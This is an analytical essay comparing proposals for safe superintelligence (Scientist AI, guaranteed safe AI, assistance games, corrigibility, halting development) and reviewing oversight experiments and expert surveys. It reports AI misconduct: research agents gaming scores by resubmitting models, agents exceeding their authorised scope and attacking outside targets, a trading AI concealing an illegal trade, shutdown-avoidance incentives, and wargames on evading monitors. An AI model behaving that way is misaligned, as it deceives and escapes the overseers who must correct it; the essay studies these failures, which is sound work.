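Bengio's 2025 proposal lists three uses for Scientist AI: speeding up science, guarding AI agents, and helping researchers build superintelligence more safely in the future. The last is close to automated alignment research, except that the helper would not be an agent. Bengio does not present Scientist AI as a complete route to safe superintelligence. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the proposal as an architectural bet that there will be less deception and power-seeking if greater capability goes into better explanations instead of more independent action.

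### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in an AI system that could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise when it was being tested and behave well only then.

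They want AI to follow the path of older kinds of engineering. About a quarter of the bridges that engineers built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The AI equivalent would have three parts:

- A world model predicts how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
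- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

For a narrow task, all three parts can be fairly simple. One of the paper's examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. People wouldn't need to understand the AI, or even the proof. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a few hundred lines of code can check it, and people can inspect that code. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest finding the proofs with a separate AI trained only on mathematics and computer science, so that it knows little about the outside world.

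If the verifier can only limit the chance of failure, even a very low limit may not be enough. Suppose each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious failure, and the actions are independent. Over a million actions, the chance of at least one serious failure is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A system that acted once a second would reach a million actions in less than twelve days. To keep the risk over a million actions at 1%, the chance of failure would have to be about one in a hundred million per action.

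Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same formula to mistakes in the world model. If the model has at most probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A useful guarantee for superintelligence would therefore have to cover everything the system does over its lifetime, including the actions of any copies.

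Critics say the world is too complex to model accurately enough for a safety guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which would make the guarantee weaker but not overstated. They also argue that an AI could only carry out a complicated takeover if it could predict the world well, in which case a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. They add that every safety plan relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit.

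The second reply is weaker than it looks, because an AI might have an accurate model that no person can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and clarity may conflict when the model has to include human behaviour. They suggest listing a range of things people might do and proving that the AI is safe whichever of them people do. But if the range includes every plausible reaction, the verifier may have to reject most useful actions.

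The safety specification is just as hard to write. "Never give harmful advice" is hard to specify because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A simpler measure of harm might work until a capable AI found harmful actions that scored well on it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. They also point out that most other approaches need some formal statement of what the AI should do.

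The paper has 17 authors, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, the main advocate of assistance games, so support for these proposals comes partly from the same people and isn't independent. The authors also chose to write together, so they aren't a representative sample of AI researchers. They argue that advanced AI needs this kind of guarantee, but don't claim that a technical solution would be enough, since it would also have to be adopted worldwide.

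### Assistance games and corrigibility

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, traces the danger to giving machines fixed objectives. Such a machine has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes machines that try to satisfy human preferences but are uncertain what those preferences are.

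Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues expressed this idea as a game between a person and a machine, now called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. To do well, the machine has to learn from the person's behaviour, ask questions and respond to feedback.

Uncertainty can give a machine a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a household robot is considering selling its owner's old car. It thinks there is a 60% chance that she would be glad, which is worth +10, and a 40% chance that she would be upset, which is worth −10. Selling the car immediately has an expected value of +2. If the robot asks first and she always answers correctly, the expected value is +6, because it sells the car only when she would be glad.

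This incentive disappears if the robot is confident enough. If it is 95% sure that she would be glad, and she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, selling immediately is worth +9 and asking +8.5. In this example, the robot benefits from asking only while it is more likely to be wrong than she is.

A superintelligence might quickly become more confident in its own judgement than in any person's, which could be harmful if it had learned people's preferences incorrectly. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even unlimited data usually can't identify a single set of preferences, because different preferences can produce the same behaviour. For example, a man who keeps losing to his daughter at chess may want to win but play badly, or he may want her to win.

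A designer could respond by starting the machine with a very wide range of possible preferences and never letting it rule any of them out completely. This would slow the growth of false confidence, but the machine would still need a good model of how people make mistakes. The mathematics also describes an ideal player but doesn't show how to train a neural network to behave like one.

Corrigibility means that an AI accepts correction, including being shut down or given new goals. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and three colleagues looked for a design that would do this reliably. One idea was to give the AI extra reward for being shut down, exactly equal to the reward it would lose. The AI would then have no reason to stop anyone from pressing the off switch, but it would also have no reason to keep the switch working or to put one in any new machine it built. The researchers found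 no design that met all their requirements.

Corrigibility researchers often aim for more than an assistance game provides. A fully corrigible AI would let people correct it even when it was sure they were wrong. An AI in an assistance game accepts a correction because it learns something from it about what people want, so it may stop deferring when it thinks it has nothing left to learn.

### Halting, and enhancing people first

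The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent many years on the theory of alignment before concluding that the research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's president, argued for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They argue that developers cannot choose an AI's goals directly, because training only selects for behaviour. Many different goals can lead to the same good behaviour until the AI gains new abilities and options. They compare this with human evolution. A taste for sweetness once helped people find high-energy food, but people later invented sweeteners that satisfy the taste and provide almost no energy.

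Engineers can usually learn from their failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be impossible with superintelligence, because an AI able to defeat humanity would leave nobody to try again. Experiments on weaker systems would help only if their results still held for a system that powerful. DeepMind's safety team is more hopeful about such experiments because it expects capabilities to grow gradually.

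A halt would provide time but would not solve the alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore suggest enhancing human intelligence so that much more capable researchers could work on it. They hope these researchers would also be better at recognising when a plan was going to fail.

The obvious difficulty is how long this would take. If enhancement required genetic changes to embryos, the first enhanced researchers would need about 25 years to grow up and train. Even a halt with only a 2% chance of breaking down each year would have a 40% chance of failing in that time. A method that worked in adults would be faster, but no known one produces gains as large as MIRI has in mind.

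Nielsen objects to enhancement itself because he thinks greater intelligence, whether in brains or computers, gives people more access to catastrophic technologies. He also worries that companies or regulators could use brain implants to control how people think. A supporter of MIRI's proposal could reply that a small group of enhanced people would still have human motives and couldn't copy themselves thousands of times. That is a good reason to fear them less than a misaligned superintelligence, but it doesn't show that they would find a way to align a superintelligence.

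### Is control impossible?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, doubts that more time or smarter researchers would be enough. Tamlyn Hunt relies on a 2022 paper by Yampolskiy in the Scientific American opinion article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, which claims that the control problem has no solution. The argument is that people don't fully understand today's AI, can't reliably predict what it will do, and would understand a superintelligence even less, so any safeguard could fail. Hunt concludes that a superintelligence would find and exploit whatever weakness remained.

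In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) studied agents that combine a language model with a general-purpose computer. They prove that no algorithm can always tell whether such an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one.

A 1936 proof by Alan Turing helps explain why. He showed that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. If an agent runs some program and launches a cyberattack if that program ever stops, a perfect safety checker would have to determine whether the program stops, which is impossible in general.

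This result rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible agent, but not a proof that one particular agent is safe. A checker could also reject any agent it can't verify as safe, though it would then reject some safe ones. Guaranteed safe AI needs only this more limited kind of checking, and developers could choose designs that are easy to verify.

The impossibility also disappears if the agent has fixed limits on its memory and running time, as every real machine does. Franco and Gershenson accept this, but they prove that deciding whether such an agent is safe is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. No known method solves every such problem quickly, and the time required may be enormous, although particular cases can be easy.

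Franco and Gershenson also show that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. For example, one agent might have a secret password but be unable to send messages, while another can send messages but has no secrets. Each is harmless until they share information. A proof that a large system is safe must therefore cover how its parts interact, as well as each part alone. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss using formal contracts between components to do this.

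None of these results proves that people could never control a superintelligence. An unpredictable system can still be under control in the ways that matter. Few people can predict a strong chess program's next move, but it will be legal because the surrounding software rejects illegal moves. This comparison is only partly reassuring, since a superintelligence would have far more ways to act, and nobody knows how to write rules that cover them all.

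Yampolskiy has also argued from a paradox. An AI ordered to disobey can't follow the order, whatever it does. This shows that no machine can obey every possible order, but people could reasonably call a machine controlled even if it refused contradictory orders.

Hunt's claim that an imperfect safeguard must eventually fail is also too strong. A constant risk adds up, as the 63% example shows. But the total can stay low if the risk keeps falling, as in the earlier example of AI systems that align their successors. Whether it would fall fast enough depends on engineering and politics, so the impossibility proofs can't settle it.

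Hunt also assumes that AI will become superintelligent "essentially overnight", leaving no time to improve an imperfect safeguard. When he raised this problem with Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, Leike replied that nothing in the real world is perfect and that a solution only has to be good enough. Yampolskiy himself told Hunt that safety research might raise the chance of success from 1% to 2%. That estimate is very pessimistic, but it does not prove that success is impossible.

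### Nielsen's objection to alignment as the goal

Nielsen thinks even complete success at alignment would not be enough, because the main danger is the power that superintelligence would provide, whether people or machines use it. Science often produces useful and dangerous knowledge together. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped lead to modern electronics and medicine but also to nuclear weapons.

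Nielsen worries that scientists may eventually discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Superintelligence could discover one much sooner and give small groups the expertise to use it. An aligned system might refuse to help them, but other developers could build systems that don't refuse. Nielsen cites an experiment in which a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic pathogens.

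The risk grows with the number of people who have access. If 100 groups could each cause a catastrophe, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the total risk would be about 1% a year. With 10,000 groups, it would be 63%. Making one company's system perfectly obedient would not reduce the risk from the other 9,999 groups.

Nielsen also thinks alignment research can make matters worse by speeding up development. Training on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very successful product, which helped start a race to build more powerful systems. Since companies already profit from making AI behave acceptably, he would prefer independent researchers to work on governance, defensive technology or slowing development.

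A common reply is that society has always adapted to new technology. Nielsen agrees that it usually does, but doubts that institutions could adapt quickly enough to superintelligence. Some dangers are also much cheaper to create than to prevent. Anyone can start a fire, yet the United States spent an estimated $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires.

Another objection, from the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, is that if one superintelligence became powerful enough to prevent anyone from building another, its alignment would matter more than anything else. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be only one part of making superintelligence safe, and a part that companies already have good reason to fund. He accepts that safe superintelligence would have to be aligned, so his argument challenges the idea that alignment is enough more strongly than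 the idea that it is necessary.

Supporters of the other proposals largely accept this limit. Bengio's theorem does not cover misuse, and Dalrymple and colleagues say that a technical solution must also spread worldwide. Nielsen claims, more controversially, that a recipe for ruin probably exists and that alignment research may do more harm than good. He compares the debate with early climate science, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions from simple models. Scientists agreed only after decades of better models and measurements.

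### Which assumptions conflict

Some of these proposals could work together. Scientist AI might supply the world model for a guaranteed safe system, and a verifier could check how a machine behaves in an assistance game. Others depend on opposite predictions about how AI will develop or what people can achieve, so evidence for one would count against another.

| Proposal or view | What it assumes | Main conflict |
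|---|---|---|
| Extending today's training | Developers will notice and correct misalignment before it becomes disastrous | MIRI thinks the first serious failure could be the last |
| Scientist AI | A very capable predictor can remain free of goals, and people won't turn it into an unsafe agent | Nielsen expects companies to build agents because they are more useful |
| Guaranteed safe AI | People can model the relevant parts of the world, define harm precisely and check proofs about real systems | Russell doubts that people can write down everything they want |
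| Assistance games | A machine can learn what people want without becoming confident in a mistake | Full corrigibility requires deference even when the machine is confident |
| Corrigibility | An AI can accept correction and pass this trait on to the machines it builds | In an assistance game, deference can end when uncertainty does |
| Halt and enhance | A halt can last long enough for enhanced researchers to find a method | DeepMind's plan relies on testing methods on increasingly capable systems, which a halt would prevent |
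| Control is impossible | No safeguard can remain good enough against a superintelligence | Every proposal above assumes that some safeguard could |

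## What experiments show, and why experts read them differently

Nobody can test an alignment method on a superintelligence, so researchers use substitutes. In some experiments, a small AI model stands in for the human supervisor and a larger one stands in for the superintelligence. In others, an AI tries to repair a fault that people already know how to measure. These experiments provide information about today's models. Experts disagree mainly about how much of it applies to systems that no person can check.

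### A weak teacher and a strong student

OpenAI's Superalignment team published the best-known of these experiments five months before the company dissolved the team. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked whether a capable model would inherit the mistakes of a less capable supervisor. They worked in three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. Some of its labels were wrong.
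2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. Its score is the strong ceiling.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling the student had recovered:

share recovered = (student − weak supervisor) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

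Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or half the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, errors included, would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

One reason to hope for a high score is that a large model has already learned a great deal from its training text. If it can write a complicated program, it has probably also learned to recognize whether the program does what the user asked. The supervisor's labels then only have to show which of its existing abilities people want it to use.

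On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2, a much older model. With the smallest supervisor it recovered only about 25%, but this rose to nearly 80% once training rewarded it for keeping confident answers that conflicted with the supervisor's labels.

Students did less well on other tasks. On chess puzzles, those with the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. A chain of intermediate models, each training the next, did better, which is mildly encouraging for the plan to have each generation of AI align its successor. But the chain helped only slightly on language tasks, and it didn't help at all on the third type of task, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer. That task is the closest of the three to real alignment training, and students usually recovered about 10% of the gap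 on it. Burns and colleagues concluded that weak supervision used in this simple way would not be enough to align superhuman models.

In the example above, a student that recovered 80% of the gap would still get 16% of the questions wrong, and the average doesn't show whether those mistakes are trivial or disastrous. Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why their test may be too easy. A superhuman model will probably understand human behaviour very well, so it may imitate its supervisors' errors more easily than GPT-4 did. And GPT-4 was trained on plenty of text by people who could do the tasks properly, whereas no such text exists for superhuman work.

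Later theory supports some of this caution. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors that depend mainly on the quality of the weak supervisor and the student's training goal. A capable student can correct the mistakes of a fairly good supervisor, but there is no guarantee that it can do the same with a bad one.

### Whether the overseer keeps up

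The 2023 experiment had a student that was trying to learn. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the stronger model is trying to win. They set AI overseers against AI opponents in four games and gave each model a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

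An overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, taken from a public website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. From the trends, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system whose general ability is 400 points higher than the first overseer's.

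| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must identify the one player secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side after two debaters argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector must spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

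A judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the figure for debate isn't much better than the others, even though it is much higher. All four rates fall further when the system is even stronger.

How the results change with capability is more interesting than the rates themselves. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. If that held for stronger models, oversight would get easier as AI improved. In Backdoor Code, greater general ability helped the opponents more than the inspectors. That result is partly reassuring, because the stronger opponents won mostly by writing programs that worked, and the hidden faults in those programs were no harder to find than in weaker opponents' working programs.

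Engels and colleagues also calculated when it helps to oversee a strong system through a chain of intermediate models. Suppose both sides gain one point of skill in the game for every point of general ability, and overseers have a 400-point advantage over equally capable opponents. Overseeing a system 400 points more capable in one step then succeeds 50% of the time. With two 200-point steps, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time, but adding more steps lowers the overall success rate. If overseers have no advantage, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps both succeed only 6% of the time. Small steps therefore help only when the overseer starts with a large enough advantage, so gradual progress does not by itself make delegation safe.

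The 9.4% figure is not the chance of controlling a superintelligence. The researchers told the opponents to deceive, so the games don't show how often a model would deceive without being told to. An AI narrator decided who won the wargames. Nobody ran the full chains. The researchers estimated their success rates by extending straight lines fitted to the results of single games. For the debate game, the researchers also assumed that the two debaters wouldn't cooperate against the judge. Engels and colleagues describe their work as a small first step and want to repeat it in more realistic settings.

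### AI systems as alignment researchers

In 2026, Anthropic published two tests of automated alignment research. In the April test, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to use a weak model to train a stronger one. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance gap between the models in a week. The copies of Claude recovered 97% in five more days, for about $18,000.

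The agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding, neither of which they had worked on. But when Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its usual training system, it made no statistically significant difference. Anthropic thinks this may only reflect the limits of an early trial of a single idea. It also noticed that the agents tended to exploit quirks of the models and data they had.

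The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, was broader. It covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and power seeking. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to repeatedly propose methods, use them to train a small model and check its score. According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method also outscored the original on a test the agents had never seen, and the chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

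Chen and colleagues could compare the agents with people on seven of the ten failures. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a published paper on one of the ten failures. The researchers had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could test and improve their ideas, while the people had to submit theirs untested. Each winning AI method was also the best of roughly 150, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved a score by three points, the top scorer would look about eight points better than it was. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human proposals they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed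 85% of the gap on average, against 20% for the average human proposal, but Anthropic says Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

Some of the improvement may have come with a loss of general ability. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of around ten points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

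A smaller test is closer to what developers plan to do. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5's work closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is the best experimental support so far for having one AI align its successor. However, the two models were only two points apart on an index of general ability where both score above 150, and people had already decided which failures to fix and how to measure them.

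All these results depend mainly on reliable measurement. Some dangerous failures may be so new or rare that nobody has a test for them, which leaves the agents with no score to improve. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training. They also expect some failures to appear only during tasks that last days, which could slow alignment research while capabilities keep improving. Their agents sometimes cheated, and a monitor caught this in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly when an agent resubmitted the same model hoping to get a better score by chance. None of those attempts became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

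The monitor was a copy of Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and another Claude model ran and graded the behavioural audits. If Claude models share a blind spot, the agents, the monitor and the auditing model could all miss the same problem.

### Warnings from newer models

OpenAI said in its *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its model GPT-6 Astra, that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor but that its reasoning had become harder to monitor. Both claims can be true, but the improvement in alignment is harder to verify when the model's reasoning is harder to monitor.

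Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying one of OpenAI's design choices and taking it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

The same year, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their authorised scope and attacked outside targets, as Business Today reported. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company found no single cause, but it did find that the biased reasoning it had looked for was becoming less common in its newer models. It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, which should help with similar cases, though it could write them only because the failure had already happened.

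### Three experts, and how their views differ

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, left his job in December 2025. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work because he thinks current strategies will be enough. In January 2026, David Dalrymple, lead author of the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer reports that the lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment. Current models had turned out better aligned than he expected, and he is optimistic about using weaker AI to oversee stronger AI.

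Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, is much more pessimistic. In September he put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. This is the insufficiency claim, at least as applied to his own company. Garriga-Alonso seems to reject that claim, so even safety specialists disagree about it.

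These three are not a representative sample. Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple made news by becoming more optimistic, and Hubinger spoke in support of a colleague who had just resigned in protest. The first two changed their minds months before OpenAI's statement about Astra and the reports of agents attacking outside targets, so their views may have changed again.

Dalrymple's upper figure of 8% is not far below Hubinger's minimum of 10%, a smaller gap than the headlines suggest. The two aren't directly comparable, because Hubinger's covers ten years and has no upper limit, while Dalrymple's, as Transformer gives it, has no time limit. A person could hold either estimate and think the risk intolerable.

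Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso also seem to largely agree about existing AI. Hubinger calls the risk from current models "low", according to GDN Online, but worries about AI that improves itself. Garriga-Alonso finds today's models kind and rather naive. They disagree about what we can conclude about future models from the good behaviour of current ones.

### From systems people can check to systems they can't

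In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso argues that models learn what people consider good from their training text, and that further training easily pushes them towards it. In one experiment he cites, an AI trader under pressure from its managers made an illegal trade and then covered it up. He thinks the model had inferred that the managers wanted this. When the researchers' instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour, it almost disappeared. In another experiment, training a model against a lie detector cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%.

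Like the developers, he would use each aligned model to help align the next. He expects some steps to go wrong, but thinks people would survive the mistakes and learn from them, because progress is smooth and no single new model would gain a decisive advantage. He is "not fully convinced" and still wants researchers to watch for signs of trouble.

One objection is that today's models behave well because they are too weak to gain much by behaving badly. A commenter in the online discussion *Suppose AI assistants similar to Claude transform the economy. Now what?* trusts current models mostly because they couldn't seize power if they tried. Garriga-Alonso replies that the models are also too weak to hide a plot in their written reasoning, and that nobody has found them plotting to take over the world. He asks why they would suddenly start.

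This is a good reply only while people can read the model's reasoning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals, and monitoring never raises a false alarm. If monitoring would reveal dangerous goals 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 1%. If it would reveal them only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 7%. OpenAI's statement about Astra therefore weakens Garriga-Alonso's argument for newer models, even though it is not evidence that Astra has dangerous goals.

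Other specialists think alignment methods have not yet been properly tested. Jan Leike, now at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger says nobody has seen how well current methods work on systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has found that basic oversight methods work better than he expected, but he thinks a lot will start to break down once models are far beyond human level.

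Experts can accept that superhuman systems are untested without being pessimists. Leike, like Garriga-Alonso, hopes that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. The two sides disagree about whether the step past human ability will resemble the earlier ones. Until that step, people can catch an AI overseer's mistakes by checking some of its work, but after it they increasingly have to trust the overseer.

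The agents' attacks fit both views. Kokotajlo told his followers in September that companies "can't even align or control their AIs today", CBS News reported. He expects smarter systems to be harder to understand. An optimist could answer that the companies found the problem, added tests and carried on, which is how learning from mistakes should work. The attacks show that release tests can miss serious misalignment, but not whether developers will keep getting the chance to correct their mistakes.

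### A result that would separate the two readings

Better scores on existing tests won't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect them. An experiment would be more useful if the two sides predicted different results.

Researchers already build "model organisms", AI models or test environments designed to show a particular kind of misalignment. Hubinger values them as a testing ground. One team could train some models with a hidden fault and others without one, and keep secret which are which. A second team would try to find the faulty models using only overseers less capable than the models being checked. The teams could then repeat the test with wider gaps in ability between overseers and models, and with each new generation of models.

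If Garriga-Alonso is right, the overseers should keep finding the faults as both sides improve. A detection rate that stayed near 90% over four generations would support that view. A fall from 90% to 50% would support the pessimists, who expect detection to get worse, especially once the models can recognise a test. The optimists and pessimists would have to write down their predictions first, or each camp could explain away the result.

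Before each release, developers could also predict how often a model will exceed its authority, and later publish how often it did. Repeated accurate forecasts would show that their tests can detect problems in advance. Anthropic failed to foresee its agents' behaviour, which counts against its tests, though one miss is little evidence about the trend.

Rare disasters would remain hard to rule out. If researchers run 1,000 independent tests and see no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million tests without a failure. Stuart Russell thinks companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to reach the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors, according to Transformer.

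Faults that researchers plant may also be easier to find than those that arise naturally. And the test works only when someone knows which models are faulty, but nobody would know whether a real superintelligence was. Even repeated successes could therefore never fully prove the optimists' case, though repeated failures could seriously weaken it.

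## Surveys of AI safety specialists

Hubinger, Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple read the evidence on alignment differently, but three people can't show how common each view is among safety specialists. Several organisations have surveyed larger groups since 2023. Nobody keeps a register of safety specialists to sample from at random, so each organisation found respondents differently. The groups are also small, from 14 to about 125 people.

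### The summit survey of February 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). Attendees of the 2026 summit answered a survey beforehand, and 59 of them agreed to make their answers public.

The organisers asked respondents for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Nobody thought the risk was negligible, but they disagreed widely about its size. The median answer was 25%, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people put the risk at 70% or more.

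The question didn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mostly of disasters such as nuclear war. The term "disempowerment" was also unclear, and some respondents said they wouldn't apply it to a future in which AI ran the world but human values still shaped it.

Even a precise estimate of the risk from AI would provide little information about routes to safe superintelligence. Suppose one respondent sees a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2100, and a 28% chance of disaster if they do. Another sees only a 30% chance that anyone builds it, but an 83% chance of disaster if they do. Both would put the overall risk at about 25%, although only the second expects superintelligence to lead to disaster if built.

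Attendees also chose, from a list of 14 sub-fields, up to three that they thought most needed significantly more resources. The most popular were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by about nine of the 58 people who answered (15%). If everyone had picked three sub-fields at random, each would have been chosen by about 21% of people.

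The organisers asked where extra resources should go, so respondents may consider technical research vital but think it is better funded than advocacy. They may also think that no technical method is promising enough to deserve a lot more money. The answers don't distinguish between these explanations.

Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. Respondents leaned very slightly towards wanting less work on takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 tended to want more, and those who expected it later tended to want less. An AI that obeyed a would-be dictator would be aligned with its user, so many of these specialists seem to share part of Nielsen's worry that alignment isn't enough.

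The most relevant evidence comes from memos that attendees wrote for the summit. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted most of the published summary of the survey and memos, and the organisers checked it. According to this summary, attendees widely agreed that current safety frameworks and evaluation practices are "necessary but insufficient". This differs from the insufficiency claim because they were mainly criticising voluntary company commitments, not alignment methods. The remedies they had in mind were stronger governance, independent oversight and more transparency.

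The memos conflicted on alignment itself. Some attendees thought alignment could be solvable and that developers had already dealt with much of the worrying behaviour in recent models. Others thought today's models are misaligned in ways that would threaten human survival if they were more capable.

Attendees also disputed whether automated alignment research is "a plan or a prediction". Some memos presented it as a workable strategy, while others expressed doubt that it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. The summary doesn't give the number on each side. OpenAI chose automated alignment research as its approach in 2023, and Anthropic tested it in 2026.

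### The dispute over the summit's sample

One critic objected sharply to the results. The critic thought the organisers had invited people partly for belonging to a particular circle, centred on effective altruism and a couple of shared offices. In the critic's account, the organisers then recommended memos by prominent members of that circle, polled the attendees, and presented the results as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

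An organiser accepted that a summit on existential risk selects for certain views, and that some talks and popular memos had stressed AI-enabled human takeover. But the organisers soon began ranking the memos by attendees' votes, and some memos they had first recommended got few votes. The organiser also thought that many attendees had answered the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda, but did not have complete data on this. The organiser thought the survey's main lesson was that the field's leaders differ widely.

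Another critic listed five groups outside the circle:

- MIRI and its allies
- campaigners for a pause in AI development
- academic machine-learning researchers
- people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact
- people who share Anthropic's outlook

An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The critic cared less about numbers than about whether the organisers had invited the strongest opponents of the prevailing view, such as Yudkowsky.

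The objection matters most for the answers on which attendees agreed. If the organisers chose people who already shared an outlook and gave them the same reading, the 43 votes for more work on AI-enabled takeover are weak evidence. The objection matters much less for the disagreements, because a group chosen for its shared outlook should agree more than the field as a whole. A dispute over automated alignment research among attendees therefore suggests at least as much dispute outside the group.

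The effect on the 25% median is harder to guess. More people from MIRI would probably have raised it, and more academics might have lowered it. Adding both would probably have widened the spread of answers.

### Rating 105 research areas

For *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues selected people by their publications rather than by invitations to a meeting. Working with the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they divided technical research on AI safety and security into 105 areas. They looked for papers typical of each area and invited the lead authors, along with some other specialists. Of the 515 people invited, 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025, about half of them academics.

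Respondents rated only the areas they knew, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They judged two statements about each:

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage.
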